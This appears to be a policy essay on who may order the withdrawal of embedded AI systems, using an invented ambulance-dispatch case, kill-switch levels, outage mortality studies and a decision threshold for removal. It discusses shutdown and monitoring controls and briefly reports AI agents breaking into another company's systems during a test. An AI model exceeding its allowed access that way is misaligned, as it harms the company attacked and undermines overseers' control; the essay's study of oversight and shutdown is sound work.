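# Who may order the withdrawal of an AI system that people depend on, and when

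## What withdrawal means and who is able to carry it out

Hospitals, power companies, armed forces and government offices now run part of their work on AI systems, and some of these systems have become hard to remove. If one turns out to be dangerous, someone may have to order it shut down, even though the shutdown could itself kill people or leave them without a service they need. Who may give that order, and on what evidence, is both a legal and an engineering question. It became a practical one in 2026, when a US government order in June led Anthropic to take two of its Claude models offline and the Pentagon, in a separate dispute, moved to remove Claude from its own systems.

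Suppose a region of two million people uses an AI system to run its ambulances. The system reads each emergency call, chooses an ambulance and a hospital, and reserves a bed there. It has done this for three years, faster than the old control room did. Then a stroke doctor notices that ambulances keep driving past her hospital when it has free beds. Staff check the records and find that the system has been listing empty beds as full, that the error is spreading from hospital to hospital, and that at least four patients have died on the longer journeys. Nobody knows why this is happening or can predict what the system will do next.

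This AI system is *embedded* because an essential service relies on it, so stopping the system disrupts the service. A *withdrawal* is any act that takes the system out of use, whether for an hour or for good. If the region moves the work elsewhere and never switches the system back on, the withdrawal is a *decommissioning*. The *fallback* is whatever takes over, here perhaps a room of dispatchers with telephones and a wall map. The dispatchers will be slower, and some callers who would have lived will die. The *removal cost* is those deaths and any other losses that the switch-off itself causes. The *trigger* is the finding that must exist before anyone may withdraw the system. For example, the region might have agreed beforehand that the duty manager may take the system down if it wrongly lists five beds in one day.

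How disruptive it is to withdraw an AI system depends a great deal on the fallback. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about financial firms, Shelby (2026) sorts AI dependencies by what happens when the AI becomes unavailable. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. It is "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and "irreducible" if there is no viable fallback and the service stops when the AI does. The ambulance region would probably call its dependency degradable. But Shelby counts a manual fallback only if it is staffed by people who still know how to work without the AI and practise often enough to stay good at it. If the region let most of its dispatchers go in the second year, its dependency is irreducible, even if its official plans list a manual fallback. *How Could AI Eliminate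 Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable replacement.

The case also shows why a trigger needs some thought, because one tied to outages would never have gone off. Every caller got an answer and an ambulance, and no screen showed an alert. Shelby calls this silent degradation, in which a model's outputs get steadily worse but still arrive on time and in the right format, so monitoring that looks for outages reports a healthy service.

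### Three questions that run together

Once the staff know about the beds, the argument will be about whether to "pull the plug". That phrase obscures three separate questions: who is able to stop the system, who has the right to order a stop, and who gets hurt if the system is stopped or kept running.

The ability to withdraw a system and the right to order its withdrawal can belong to different people. Suppose the company supplying a model for ambulance dispatch could cut it off within seconds but doesn't know how many dispatchers are on shift. The regional health authority has the legal right to order a withdrawal, which makes it the *authorizer*, but it has no login to the system. The people who will wait longer for an ambulance have neither the means nor the right to withdraw the system, and most have never heard of it.

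In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) asks four separate questions of any stopping arrangement: what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The European Union's AI Act deals with the first and neglects the rest. It requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, and it requires those who deploy them to suspend them when they have reason to think there is a risk. As Perez reads it, the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence it must rest on, or when the system may start again. Perez treats the harm caused by stopping a system as one of the technical matters, which seems to give it too little weight when the system is running ambulances.

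Perez also used two language models from rival laboratories to code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm. Of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, someone usually had a practical way to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud, biased scoring and the like, but nobody had clear authority to use it. In such cases involving vehicles, robots and systems that act on their own, the technical means was mostly what was lacking. The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop dangerous systems, since a system that somebody switches off before it hurts anyone may never get into the database. The split between missing authority and missing means is more useful, though the ambulance system doesn't fit neatly on either side, because it produces information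 about beds and vehicles move in response.

### Who is able to stop the system

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a short guide to the technical side of withdrawal published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, describes a kill switch as something that lets an organization rapidly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to harm. In politics, the phrase often also includes the legal power to order the shutdown. A kill switch can operate at many "intervention levels", from the chips and buildings a system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. The party with technical control at a level is the "intervention owner", which may not be the company that developed the AI. Each level has both precise and broad tools. For example, a network company can block a single internet address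 or cut many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them.

In the ambulance case, the *operator*, the ambulance service, has the nearest switch. An AI model only produces output. A separate program, which holds the passwords to the bed registry and the dispatch radio, turns that output into action, and Perez points out that this program is conventional software that conventional measures can halt. The ambulance service could revoke the password to the bed registry and leave everything else running, and nothing outside the region would stop. Commercial products already offer such choices. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The operator usually cannot repair the model,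 though.

The *supplier*, the company that develops the model or serves it to others, can do that. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, it can also close one customer's account, remove a feature for everybody or take the model off the market. It can limit a withdrawal to certain users only if it can identify them. The June order was directed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality and so, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone. If the supplier of the ambulance model withdrew it entirely, whatever else customers had built on it would also stop working, perhaps including the poison-control line in the next region.

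A cloud company, which rents out computers, can suspend an account or the machines assigned to it. A data-centre company, which runs the buildings that house those computers, can switch off a rack or the whole building. Neither necessarily knows what the software on the machines is for, and either action may also stop other customers' work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible measures as a ladder of six rungs and put shutting down a facility on the fourth, after the developer's own options. They note that a court order could compel an unwilling operator but would take time. The last rung is cutting electricity from the grid, which they rank as the least precise and most costly measure.

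Network providers can make a service unreachable while the machines stay on. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Architecture* describes a precedent outside AI, in which a federal agency may notify an internet company of illegal activity on a website under its control, and the company can then make the site inaccessible. Blocking one address is fairly precise. Isolating a whole data centre is harder because it means contacting many private firms, including the carriers, the internet exchanges and the companies that rent out space in the building. It also cuts off anyone else who shares the connection. If the ambulance system's connection also carries the hospitals' patient records, the hospitals lose access to those too.

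The chips also have an owner, often the cloud company or the supplier, who at present can do little more than unplug them. Some proposals would give a switch to an outside body. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested chips that work only under an "operating license". According to the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), which opposed the idea, data centres would have to renew their license keys periodically to keep the chips unlocked. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, imagines a much tighter control, under which the system does not operate unless a message reaches each chip every minute. This is a worrying design for an embedded system, because a fault in the signal would affect chips in the same way whether they were dispatching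 ambulances or generating advertisements, and could stop the ambulances without anyone having decided to stop them.

So the parties at the bottom of this stack can often stop the most systems, even though they know the least about what depends on them. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that anyone issuing a shutdown order should first work out where the incident is coming from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. For an embedded system, the list should also include whether the fallback is ready.

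### Where the model runs

Which of these parties actually holds a usable switch depends heavily on how the operator obtained the model.

In a *hosted* arrangement, the model runs on computers that the supplier controls, and the operator sends it requests over a network. Either can therefore withdraw the system. The operator can stop sending requests, and the supplier can stop answering them. The supplier can also change the model or slow it down. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a cutoff at this local level is "probably technically trivial". The drawback is that the ambulance service can lose its dispatcher because of someone else's decision, made for reasons unrelated to its work.

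An *installed* copy runs on the operator's own network or on machines it rents. The supplier may keep rights under the contract, but those rights don't give it the means to shut the copy down. Colgan and colleagues give the example of a developer that licenses its model to a firm for private use. The license governs what the firm may build and sell, but leaves the developer with no operational control over the resulting system or its hardware. (The claim that Claude had no remote off-switch in classified military networks concerns an arrangement like this.) Suppliers may still have slower leverage. An article in Lawfare about Europe's reliance on American technology describes a kill switch as cutting off the access or updates that a system needs to keep running. How quickly that works depends on the software. A copy that needs no outside connection could run for a long time without updates,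 though it would become outdated, so an authorizer who wanted it off the same day would have to go to the operator.

An *open-weight* model is one whose supplier has published the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them and run their own copy. The supplier can take down the download page but cannot withdraw the copies already made. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how AI companies might respond to incidents, excludes such models because the restrictions it discusses would be "largely unenforceable" for them. Finding all the copies would also be hard. Colgan and colleagues observe that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and that the sites that can do it are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

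The region can still switch off its own ambulance system. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can stop that copy the same day, and no supplier can stop that copy against the region's will. But nobody can stop an open-weight model everywhere and for everyone. An order to "shut down the model" when the danger lies in one region's use of it may therefore require far more than is necessary, or something that nobody can do.

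### Measures short of a full stop

Withdrawal can be partial, although people arguing about it in public often treat it as all or nothing. O'Brien and colleagues list many smaller steps, most of which have a counterpart in the ambulance case.

| Measure | What it would mean for the ambulances | Who could usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The system takes a limited number of calls an hour; dispatchers take the rest | Supplier of a hosted model, or operator |
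| Disabling one function | The system still sends ambulances; nurses assign the beds | Operator, sometimes supplier |
| Limiting autonomy | The system proposes and a dispatcher approves each decision | Operator |
| Reverting to an earlier version | Last spring's model comes back into service | Supplier of a hosted model; operator of an installed one, if it kept the old copy |
| Full shutdown | The fallback takes every call | Operator, or supplier of a hosted model |
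| Decommissioning | The region moves the work elsewhere for good | Operator |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require certain powerful systems to support throttling and suspension as well as shutdown, according to TechTarget.

Milder measures are not always safer for an embedded system. A cap on calls may do little harm on a quiet day but a great deal after a motorway pile-up, when the overflow falls on a handful of dispatchers. Reverting to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues mention that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions too when it cannot tell. For the region, the most attractive first step is probably to stop using the system for bed assignment, where the known fault lies. But the cause is still unknown, so the fault may affect its other tasks too.

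O'Brien and colleagues also suggest exempting customers whose work is critical to safety. In one invented scenario, some users misuse a company's model, so the company limits how often people may use it but exempts a pre-approved list of customers that includes emergency services. In another, the company removes its model for everyone because attackers might take over the approved accounts, but first helps safety-critical customers switch to weaker systems or human operators. Such exemptions make sense when the danger comes from other users, but in the ambulance case it comes from the emergency service's own use, so an exemption would allow the deaths to continue.

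O'Brien and colleagues would have some restrictions start automatically, where failure is fast, and leave others to people, where the decision needs deliberation. OpenAI combines the two approaches. After its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, it adopted a rule that responders to an alarm must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default for a test that can wait until morning. A region that adopted the same rule for ambulance dispatch would need dispatchers who could take over within half an hour at any time of day.

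They would also need to know what they were taking over. Chemical plants have long had this problem. Perez explains that shutting one down abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators close it down in a fixed order. The EU's stop button must also bring a system to a halt "in a safe state". For the ambulance system, that would require at least that, before the system goes off, a dispatcher has a list of every ambulance on the road, the patient in it and the hospital expecting them.

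## What it costs to remove a system that people rely on

There seems to be no published count of deaths from removing an AI system that a hospital or an emergency service relied on, so nobody can look up how many people would die if the region switched off its dispatch system tonight. The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026 caused losses to users, but it didn't produce such a count. The closest evidence comes from hospitals that suddenly lost their computers and cities that suddenly lost their electricity. Only a handful of studies concern AI itself, and they measure how well doctors work without their usual AI assistance, not how many patients die.

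### Hospitals without their computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect on US hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to try to detect cyberattacks, so they recorded the failure as it happened. Every few hours, their software checked whether the internet-facing services of 2,232 hospitals responded. At 759 of the hospitals, or 34%, at least one service stopped responding right after the update. The team tried to identify the purpose of each of the 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitors, medical scans and portals for transferring patients between hospitals.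 Most of the outages lasted less than six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

The scans measured how far the failure spread and how long it lasted, but not whether it hurt anyone. An unresponsive connection is only a sign of trouble inside the hospital, where staff may have found a workaround. All the hospitals used records software from one company, Epic.

The best hospital evidence on deaths comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment to unlock them. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, matches 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with claims data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. A hospital can't foresee the date of an attack, so the timing works a little like an experiment. The paper compares patients who were in a hospital on the day it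 was attacked with patients who had left in the previous five weeks, and then measures how much that difference departs from the same difference at other hospitals. The in-hospital death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points (about 21%) relative to other hospitals in the same state, a result that was only marginally significant. Relative to hospitals that were attacked later, it rose by 1.2 points (36%), or roughly one extra death for every hundred Medicare patients in the hospital at the time. The version published in 2026 puts the rise at 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

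However, the working paper also reports that deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise. Some of the patients may have died in hospital a little sooner than they otherwise would have, or the effect may be too small to detect among a larger number of deaths.

A ransomware attack is also more disruptive than most withdrawals would be. It disables many systems at once, at a time the attacker chooses, and recovery is slow. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a paper on the CrowdStrike incident, hospitals that switch to emergency procedures after an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average. An authorizer who switches off one AI system on a weekday morning, with dispatchers already on duty, should expect less disruption.

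### Cities without power

Researchers can count deaths from a power cut more broadly. They estimate how many people would normally have died in a city or country on those days, given the season, the weather and earlier years, and subtract that from the number who did die. The difference, called excess deaths, includes people whose deaths no doctor would have blamed on the power cut.

In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell compared deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout with the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005. Accidental deaths more than doubled and other deaths rose by about 25%, for a total of roughly 90 excess deaths. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of the month, so the blackout doesn't seem to have only hastened deaths that were a few days away. Two days is a very short period to measure, though, and the plausible range for the rise in accidental deaths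 is 28% to 287%.

The deaths caused by the Texas power cuts of February 2021 are harder to count, because the cuts came during a severe winter storm that would have killed people anyway. The state's official count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 of them were from cold and 25 from the worsening of an existing illness, for example after an interruption to dialysis or oxygen. The statistician Ariel Karlinsky estimated 814 excess deaths. HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reports that he blamed most of them on the power cuts, because neighbouring states had bad weather but kept their power and showed no such excess. His argument is reasonable, but he also had to separate out deaths from COVID-19, and he told Texas lawmakers that the number was "very, very preliminary", according to KUT (2022).

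The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal for about ten hours on April 28, 2025, came in mild weather, so extreme heat or cold doesn't complicate estimates of the deaths it caused. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, predicted normal mortality in 22 regions from data going back to 2010. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and found no clear excess in Portugal. Officials had confirmed seven deaths in Spain. Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72, with a range extending well below zero. It may have fallen because very frail people died a few days early, or the later days may have added noise. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier used Spain's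 national mortality monitoring system to estimate 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with a range that also included zero.

Even a year later, with good national records, experts can't say whether a nationwide blackout killed seven people or a few hundred. A regional health authority will know much less about its ambulances on the night it has to decide. It should probably assume that the deaths it can trace directly are only part of the total. It should assume the same about deaths from the faulty bed list, of which four are known, so it is hard to say whether undercounting strengthens or weakens the case for withdrawal.

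The power cut in Spain also stopped death notifications from reaching the monitoring system for a few days. Switching off an AI system could easily cause a similar problem. If the dispatch system also records how long each patient waited, switching it off would hide how badly the fallback was doing.

In all these events the harm fell mostly on people who depended heavily on what had failed. In Spain the clearest excess was among women over 84. In New York, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods nearly 17% do, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Nursing homes are an extreme case. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) compared 231 Texas homes that lost power or water in the 2021 storm with 943 that lost neither. After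 the storm, weekly mortality in the homes with outages was 0.13 percentage points higher than the trend in the other homes would have predicted. The increase was 0.60 points in homes that lost both power and water, and not statistically significant in homes that lost only one. Homes may usually be able to cope with one failure but not two, although *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, linked power loss alone to roughly 25% higher mortality within a week. The Texas homes reported their own outages and didn't record how long they lasted, so the comparison is crude.

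### Why a service can end up worse than before the AI

Removing an AI system can leave a service worse off than it was before the system was introduced. The ambulance region managed for decades with telephones and a wall map, but it has since let most of its dispatchers go, and those who stayed have spent three years watching a screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tried to measure this kind of change. They looked back at the work of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The tool marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the tool arrived,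 the share was 28.4%. Afterwards, the clinics used the tool on some days and not on others. The share was 22.4% on days without it and 25.3% on days with it.

Taken at face value, these numbers show two different losses from removal. If the clinics had removed the tool for good at that point, they would have lost about three percentage points, from 25.3% to 22.4%. They would also have been six points worse off than if they had never had the tool. The three-point loss matters to somebody deciding whether to switch off a system already in use, while the six-point loss matters more to somebody deciding whether to install one. The tool may not have helped the clinics even while it was running, since 25.3% is below where they started, although that difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors.

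There are good reasons to treat the numbers with caution, however. The study compared two three-month periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results were partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, and point out that the later group contained more men, which should have raised the detection rate. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen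 Mary University of London, still warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a later review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The experienced doctors' detection rate for polyps of at least five millimetres did not change significantly, at 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. The inexperienced doctors did better with the tool than without it, and after losing it they did about as well as they had at the start, after adjustment for the mix of patients. Pedersen and colleagues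 also discuss a Japanese study in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial on that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but doctors might well improve over three years for other reasons.

The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without the tool on days when they knew it would soon be back, whereas the Norwegians had lost it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any lost skill may return once the AI is gone. Alternatively, removing the tool may have made little difference to the experienced Norwegians, because it had never improved their results and they may not have relied on it.

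The evidence that AI permanently erodes the skills of experienced professionals therefore looks weak so far. This is only mildly reassuring for the ambulance region, because the experienced doctors in these studies had all learned to work without AI and continued to do so. A dispatcher hired last year has never run the control room by hand, and the dispatchers who left won't return just because they could regain their skills.

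### What the removal cost consists of

For planning, it helps to split the removal cost into four parts: what the service loses at the moment of switch-off, the errors people make while changing over, the slower manual work that follows, and the time it takes to certify a replacement. The last two multiply each other:

removal cost = immediate loss + switching errors + (daily cost of manual work × days until a replacement is ready)

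Suppose, with invented figures, that one caller dies in the confusion of the first hour after a dispatch system is switched off, and two more die because dispatchers misread or lose information during the changeover. After that, slower dispatch causes one death every four days. If the region needs 120 days to choose, test and approve another system, the removal causes 1 + 2 + (0.25 × 120), or 33 deaths. Thirty of those come from the long wait and only three from the switch-off, which is what people tend to picture. If an approved replacement were available in four days, the total would be four deaths.

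Each part of the loss grows as the service comes to depend more on the system. The immediate loss depends on how much is in progress when the system stops. When the region first installed the system, it suggested which ambulance to send, and a person dispatched it. Now the system may hold the only record of which beds it has reserved for which patients.

The more systems exchange data with an AI, the more errors staff make when switching away from it, because they must replace each connection with a phone call or a sheet of paper. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers, and that doing so is associated with a higher risk of medical error.

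How much is lost each day that staff work manually depends on how many people can still do the work and how much of it there is. The ransomware study gives some idea of how this varies between tasks. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17–25% fewer patients and received 26% fewer by ambulance, but their outpatient revenue from imaging, which hardly works without computers, fell by 44%. If a region has used AI to handle more calls with fewer people, its whole control room is now closer to imaging in how little it can do without the system.

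Certification takes longer when the old system did more, because there is more to test and more organizations have to approve the result. The length of this process also became an issue in the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Even a finished replacement may take time to install. CrowdStrike had a repair for its faulty update, but someone had to go to each computer and apply it by hand. Officials will face pressure to skip the testing, particularly if people are dying during the wait. If they skipped it, the region would risk replacing a system that has a known fault with one that nobody has checked.

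### How fallbacks lower the cost

Hospitals have *downtime procedures* for working when their computers fail, typically with paper charts, printed patient lists and telephone calls. These mainly reduce the immediate loss and the switching errors. An ambulance service could similarly print the location of every vehicle and the state of every ward once an hour. In this case, the ward information would have to come from the hospitals, because a list from the faulty system would still show some free beds as full.

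A second supplier reduces the wait for a replacement, unless its product runs on the same model as the first. Ransomware attacks on hospitals offer some indirect evidence that spare capacity elsewhere saves lives. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals near an attacked one took in nearly all of the emergency patients it could no longer treat, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. This worked because the neighbouring hospitals still had their computers. It would have worked less well on the day of the CrowdStrike failure, when hundreds of hospitals had trouble at the same time. Similarly, Texas could not draw on other states for power in 2021 because its grid is separate from theirs. A region that switches off its own copy of an AI model may be able to borrow dispatchers from a neighbouring region, but if the supplier withdraws the model from everyone, all of its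 customers will be looking for help at the same time.

An earlier model that the region has kept installed and approved would be quicker still, provided that it doesn't have the same fault. Keeping it ready takes continuing work, because the hospitals and radios it connects to will change. Keeping trained dispatchers on the payroll when they have little to do is also a continuing expense. The AI was attractive because it saved money, and maintaining a fallback uses up some of those savings, so a region under financial pressure is likely to cut its fallback just as its need for one grows.

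The Polish study casts doubt on drills, the usual remedy for lost practice. After the AI tool arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, far more practice than any drill would provide, yet their detection rate seems to have fallen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less focused and less motivated when they have to decide without it. If so, running a monthly drill for dispatchers isn't enough, and someone also has to measure how well they perform. A drill that runs the control room by hand for a busy Friday evening, and counts the extra minutes each patient waits, would give the region a rough estimate of how much manual work delays patients each day, which is otherwise close to a guess.

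Withdrawal also does less harm if the region can take away only part of a system. O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed such partial measures in a 2023 paper, borrowing from security teams, which often respond to a computer break-in by first containing the problem. They also wanted AI companies to agree with their customers in advance that such steps were allowed, to avoid arguments during an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act included the same idea three years later, though its drafters may not have taken it from this paper.

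The ransomware data offer some support for the idea. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed treatment, the in-hospital death rate rose by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 points across all 74. Milder disruption seems to have caused fewer deaths, although hospitals that kept more of their systems running may have been better prepared in other ways. If the ambulance region handed only bed assignment to its nurses, it would find out within a few hours whether they could keep up.

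## How to decide when removal costs fewer lives than waiting

Instead of switching its system off tonight or running it forever, the ambulance region can usually keep it on for a few weeks while it hires dispatchers and tests a fallback, and then switch it off. Fewer people die under this plan unless something terrible happens in the meantime, so the choice depends on how likely that is.

### The threshold

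Let C₀ be the number of people who die if the region removes the system immediately, and C₁ the number who die if it removes the system in an orderly way once the fallback is ready. L is the number who die if the system fails catastrophically, and p is the chance that it does so while the region is still building the fallback. Waiting then costs C₁ + pL deaths on average, and immediate removal costs fewer if

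C₀ < C₁ + pL

Solving for p gives the threshold, the probability above which the region should remove the system now:

p* = (C₀ − C₁) / L

The top of the fraction is the number of lives that waiting saves if all goes well. (Strictly, C₁ should count only if the catastrophe doesn't happen first, but this hardly changes the answer when L is large.)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the region has so few dispatchers left that switching off tonight would kill 200 people, rather than the 33 in the earlier example. Switching off after 60 days of preparation would kill 10. The system also writes to hospital records, and engineers fear that the fault could spread through them and corrupt drug doses across the country. They estimate that this could kill 50,000 people. The threshold is then (200 − 10) / 50,000, or 0.38%, which is about 1 in 260. If the chance of that failure within 60 days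 is higher, switching off tonight would kill fewer people on average.

Many people would probably guess a higher figure. If an engineer tells the health authority that the system will almost certainly be fine for two months, and means that she is 99% sure, the remaining 1% risk is a reason to switch the system off.

The formula still leaves out the harm the system is already doing. If the false bed list causes one death every two days, it will cause 30 during the wait, and those deaths count against waiting. The threshold falls to (200 − 10 − 30) / 50,000, or 0.32%. If the list were causing more than 190 deaths in 60 days, the region should switch the system off even if nobody feared a catastrophe. The formula also treats one certain death as equal to a 1% chance of a hundred deaths, a moral assumption that not everyone accepts.

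A partial restriction changes the answer considerably. Suppose the region removes the system's access to hospital records and has nurses assign the beds. This causes 50 deaths in total, including those from the later orderly removal, and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 80%. Expected deaths are then 50 + 0.2pL. The table compares the three options.

| Chance of catastrophe in 60 days | Wait | Restrict | Remove now |
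|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 35 | 55 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| 0.38% | 200 | 88 | 200 |
| 1.5% | 760 | 200 | 200 |
| 3% | 1,510 | 350 | 200 |

Waiting is best when p is below 0.1%, restriction from 0.1% to 1.5%, and full removal above that. At the old threshold of 0.38%, where waiting and removal were equally bad, restriction saves more than a hundred lives compared with either. But this depends heavily on the restriction cutting the risk by 80%, a figure that is hard to estimate when nobody knows the cause of the fault. If the restriction cut the risk by only 20%, it would not be the best choice at any value of p.

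### What an alarm should change

Officials will often have to make this decision just after an alarm. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alarm for 90% of the systems that are going to fail catastrophically and for 5% of those that aren't. It is tempting to conclude that a system that sets it off is 90% likely to be dangerous. The actual figure depends on how likely the danger was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two:

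chance of danger after an alarm = (prior × 90%) / (prior × 90% + (1 − prior) × 5%)

With a prior of 0.1%, 100 out of 100,000 such systems will fail. The alarm goes off for 90 of those and for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8%. With a prior of 0.01%, about 9 alarms in 5,009 are real, or 0.18%.

In the ambulance case, a probability of 1.8% justifies full removal, while 0.18% justifies only restriction. Two officials could interpret the same alarm correctly and still recommend different actions because they already disagreed about the system. They would do better to discuss that disagreement before an alarm. With this tool, an alarm justifies full removal only if the prior probability was above about 0.085%, and restriction only if it was above about 0.006%. Lawmakers who write triggers into bills also assume a prior probability, even if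 they don't realize it.

For rare dangers, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few dangerous systems the tool misses. If the tool's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, an alarm would raise the probability of danger from 0.01% to 0.9%. If the tool caught every dangerous system but kept the 5% rate, an alarm would raise it only to 0.2%. With the original tool, one alarm raises the probability to 0.18%, and a second alarm from an independent tool that is equally accurate would raise it to about 3%, enough for full removal. But two tools that read the same log will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second alarm would add little.

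### Problems with the rule

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows p. Hospitals have no record of dispatch systems corrupting drug doses, so they can't work out a rate. But the region only needs to know which of the three ranges p falls in, and the range for restriction is fairly wide, with an upper end 15 times its lower end. This helps somewhat, but well-informed people's estimates for a kind of failure that has never happened can differ by a factor of 100, and the formula can't settle a disagreement that large.

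A large L can cause a worse problem, because it makes the threshold very low. If the catastrophe would kill all two million people in the region, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,500. If it would kill everyone on Earth, the threshold is about 1 in 42 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, so anyone who could describe a way for the system to cause human extinction would have an argument for removing it immediately. The same argument would apply to many other systems, and perhaps to the removal itself, which might also have a remote chance of causing disaster. In practice, officials probably have to count only the catastrophes they have some evidence could happen, and accept that they may miss one that nobody foresaw.

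The number of deaths that removal would cause, C₀, can also rise while officials wait. If more dispatchers leave and C₀ grows from 200 to 400, the threshold roughly doubles, to 0.78%. A system with a 0.5% risk would be above the threshold this year and below it next year without becoming any safer, and officials could postpone its removal indefinitely. The formula makes sense only if someone is building the fallback during the wait and has a date for finishing it.

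On the other hand, waiting can provide information. Suppose p is 0.5%, and engineers can run a two-day test that will show for certain whether the system is going to fail. If the risk is the same on each of the 60 days, running the system during the test would cause about 8 expected deaths. Including deaths from the removal that follows, which is immediate if the test finds the danger and orderly if it doesn't, the total is about 19, compared with 100 for restricting the system and 200 for removing it at once. If the test took 30 days, the total would be about 135, and restriction would be better. Wanting more data is a much weaker reason to wait when there is no particular test in mind and no end date.

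### Precaution and the deaths it can cause

Anyone who distrusts all these estimates may prefer a precautionary rule, under which officials withdraw a system that might do grave harm unless somebody can show that it is safe. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) quotes a milder European Commission version that lets authorities act against a health risk before they know how real or serious it is.

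There is a good case for some such rule. The people best placed to estimate p are often those who built the system or chose to buy it, and they have reasons to hope it is low. A region that stops a harmless system by mistake can restart it, whereas it can't undo 50,000 deaths. The 200 deaths caused by the switch-off are also irreversible, though. According to Neidell and colleagues, the main objection to the precautionary principle is that it considers the risk of one course of action and ignores the risk of the alternative.

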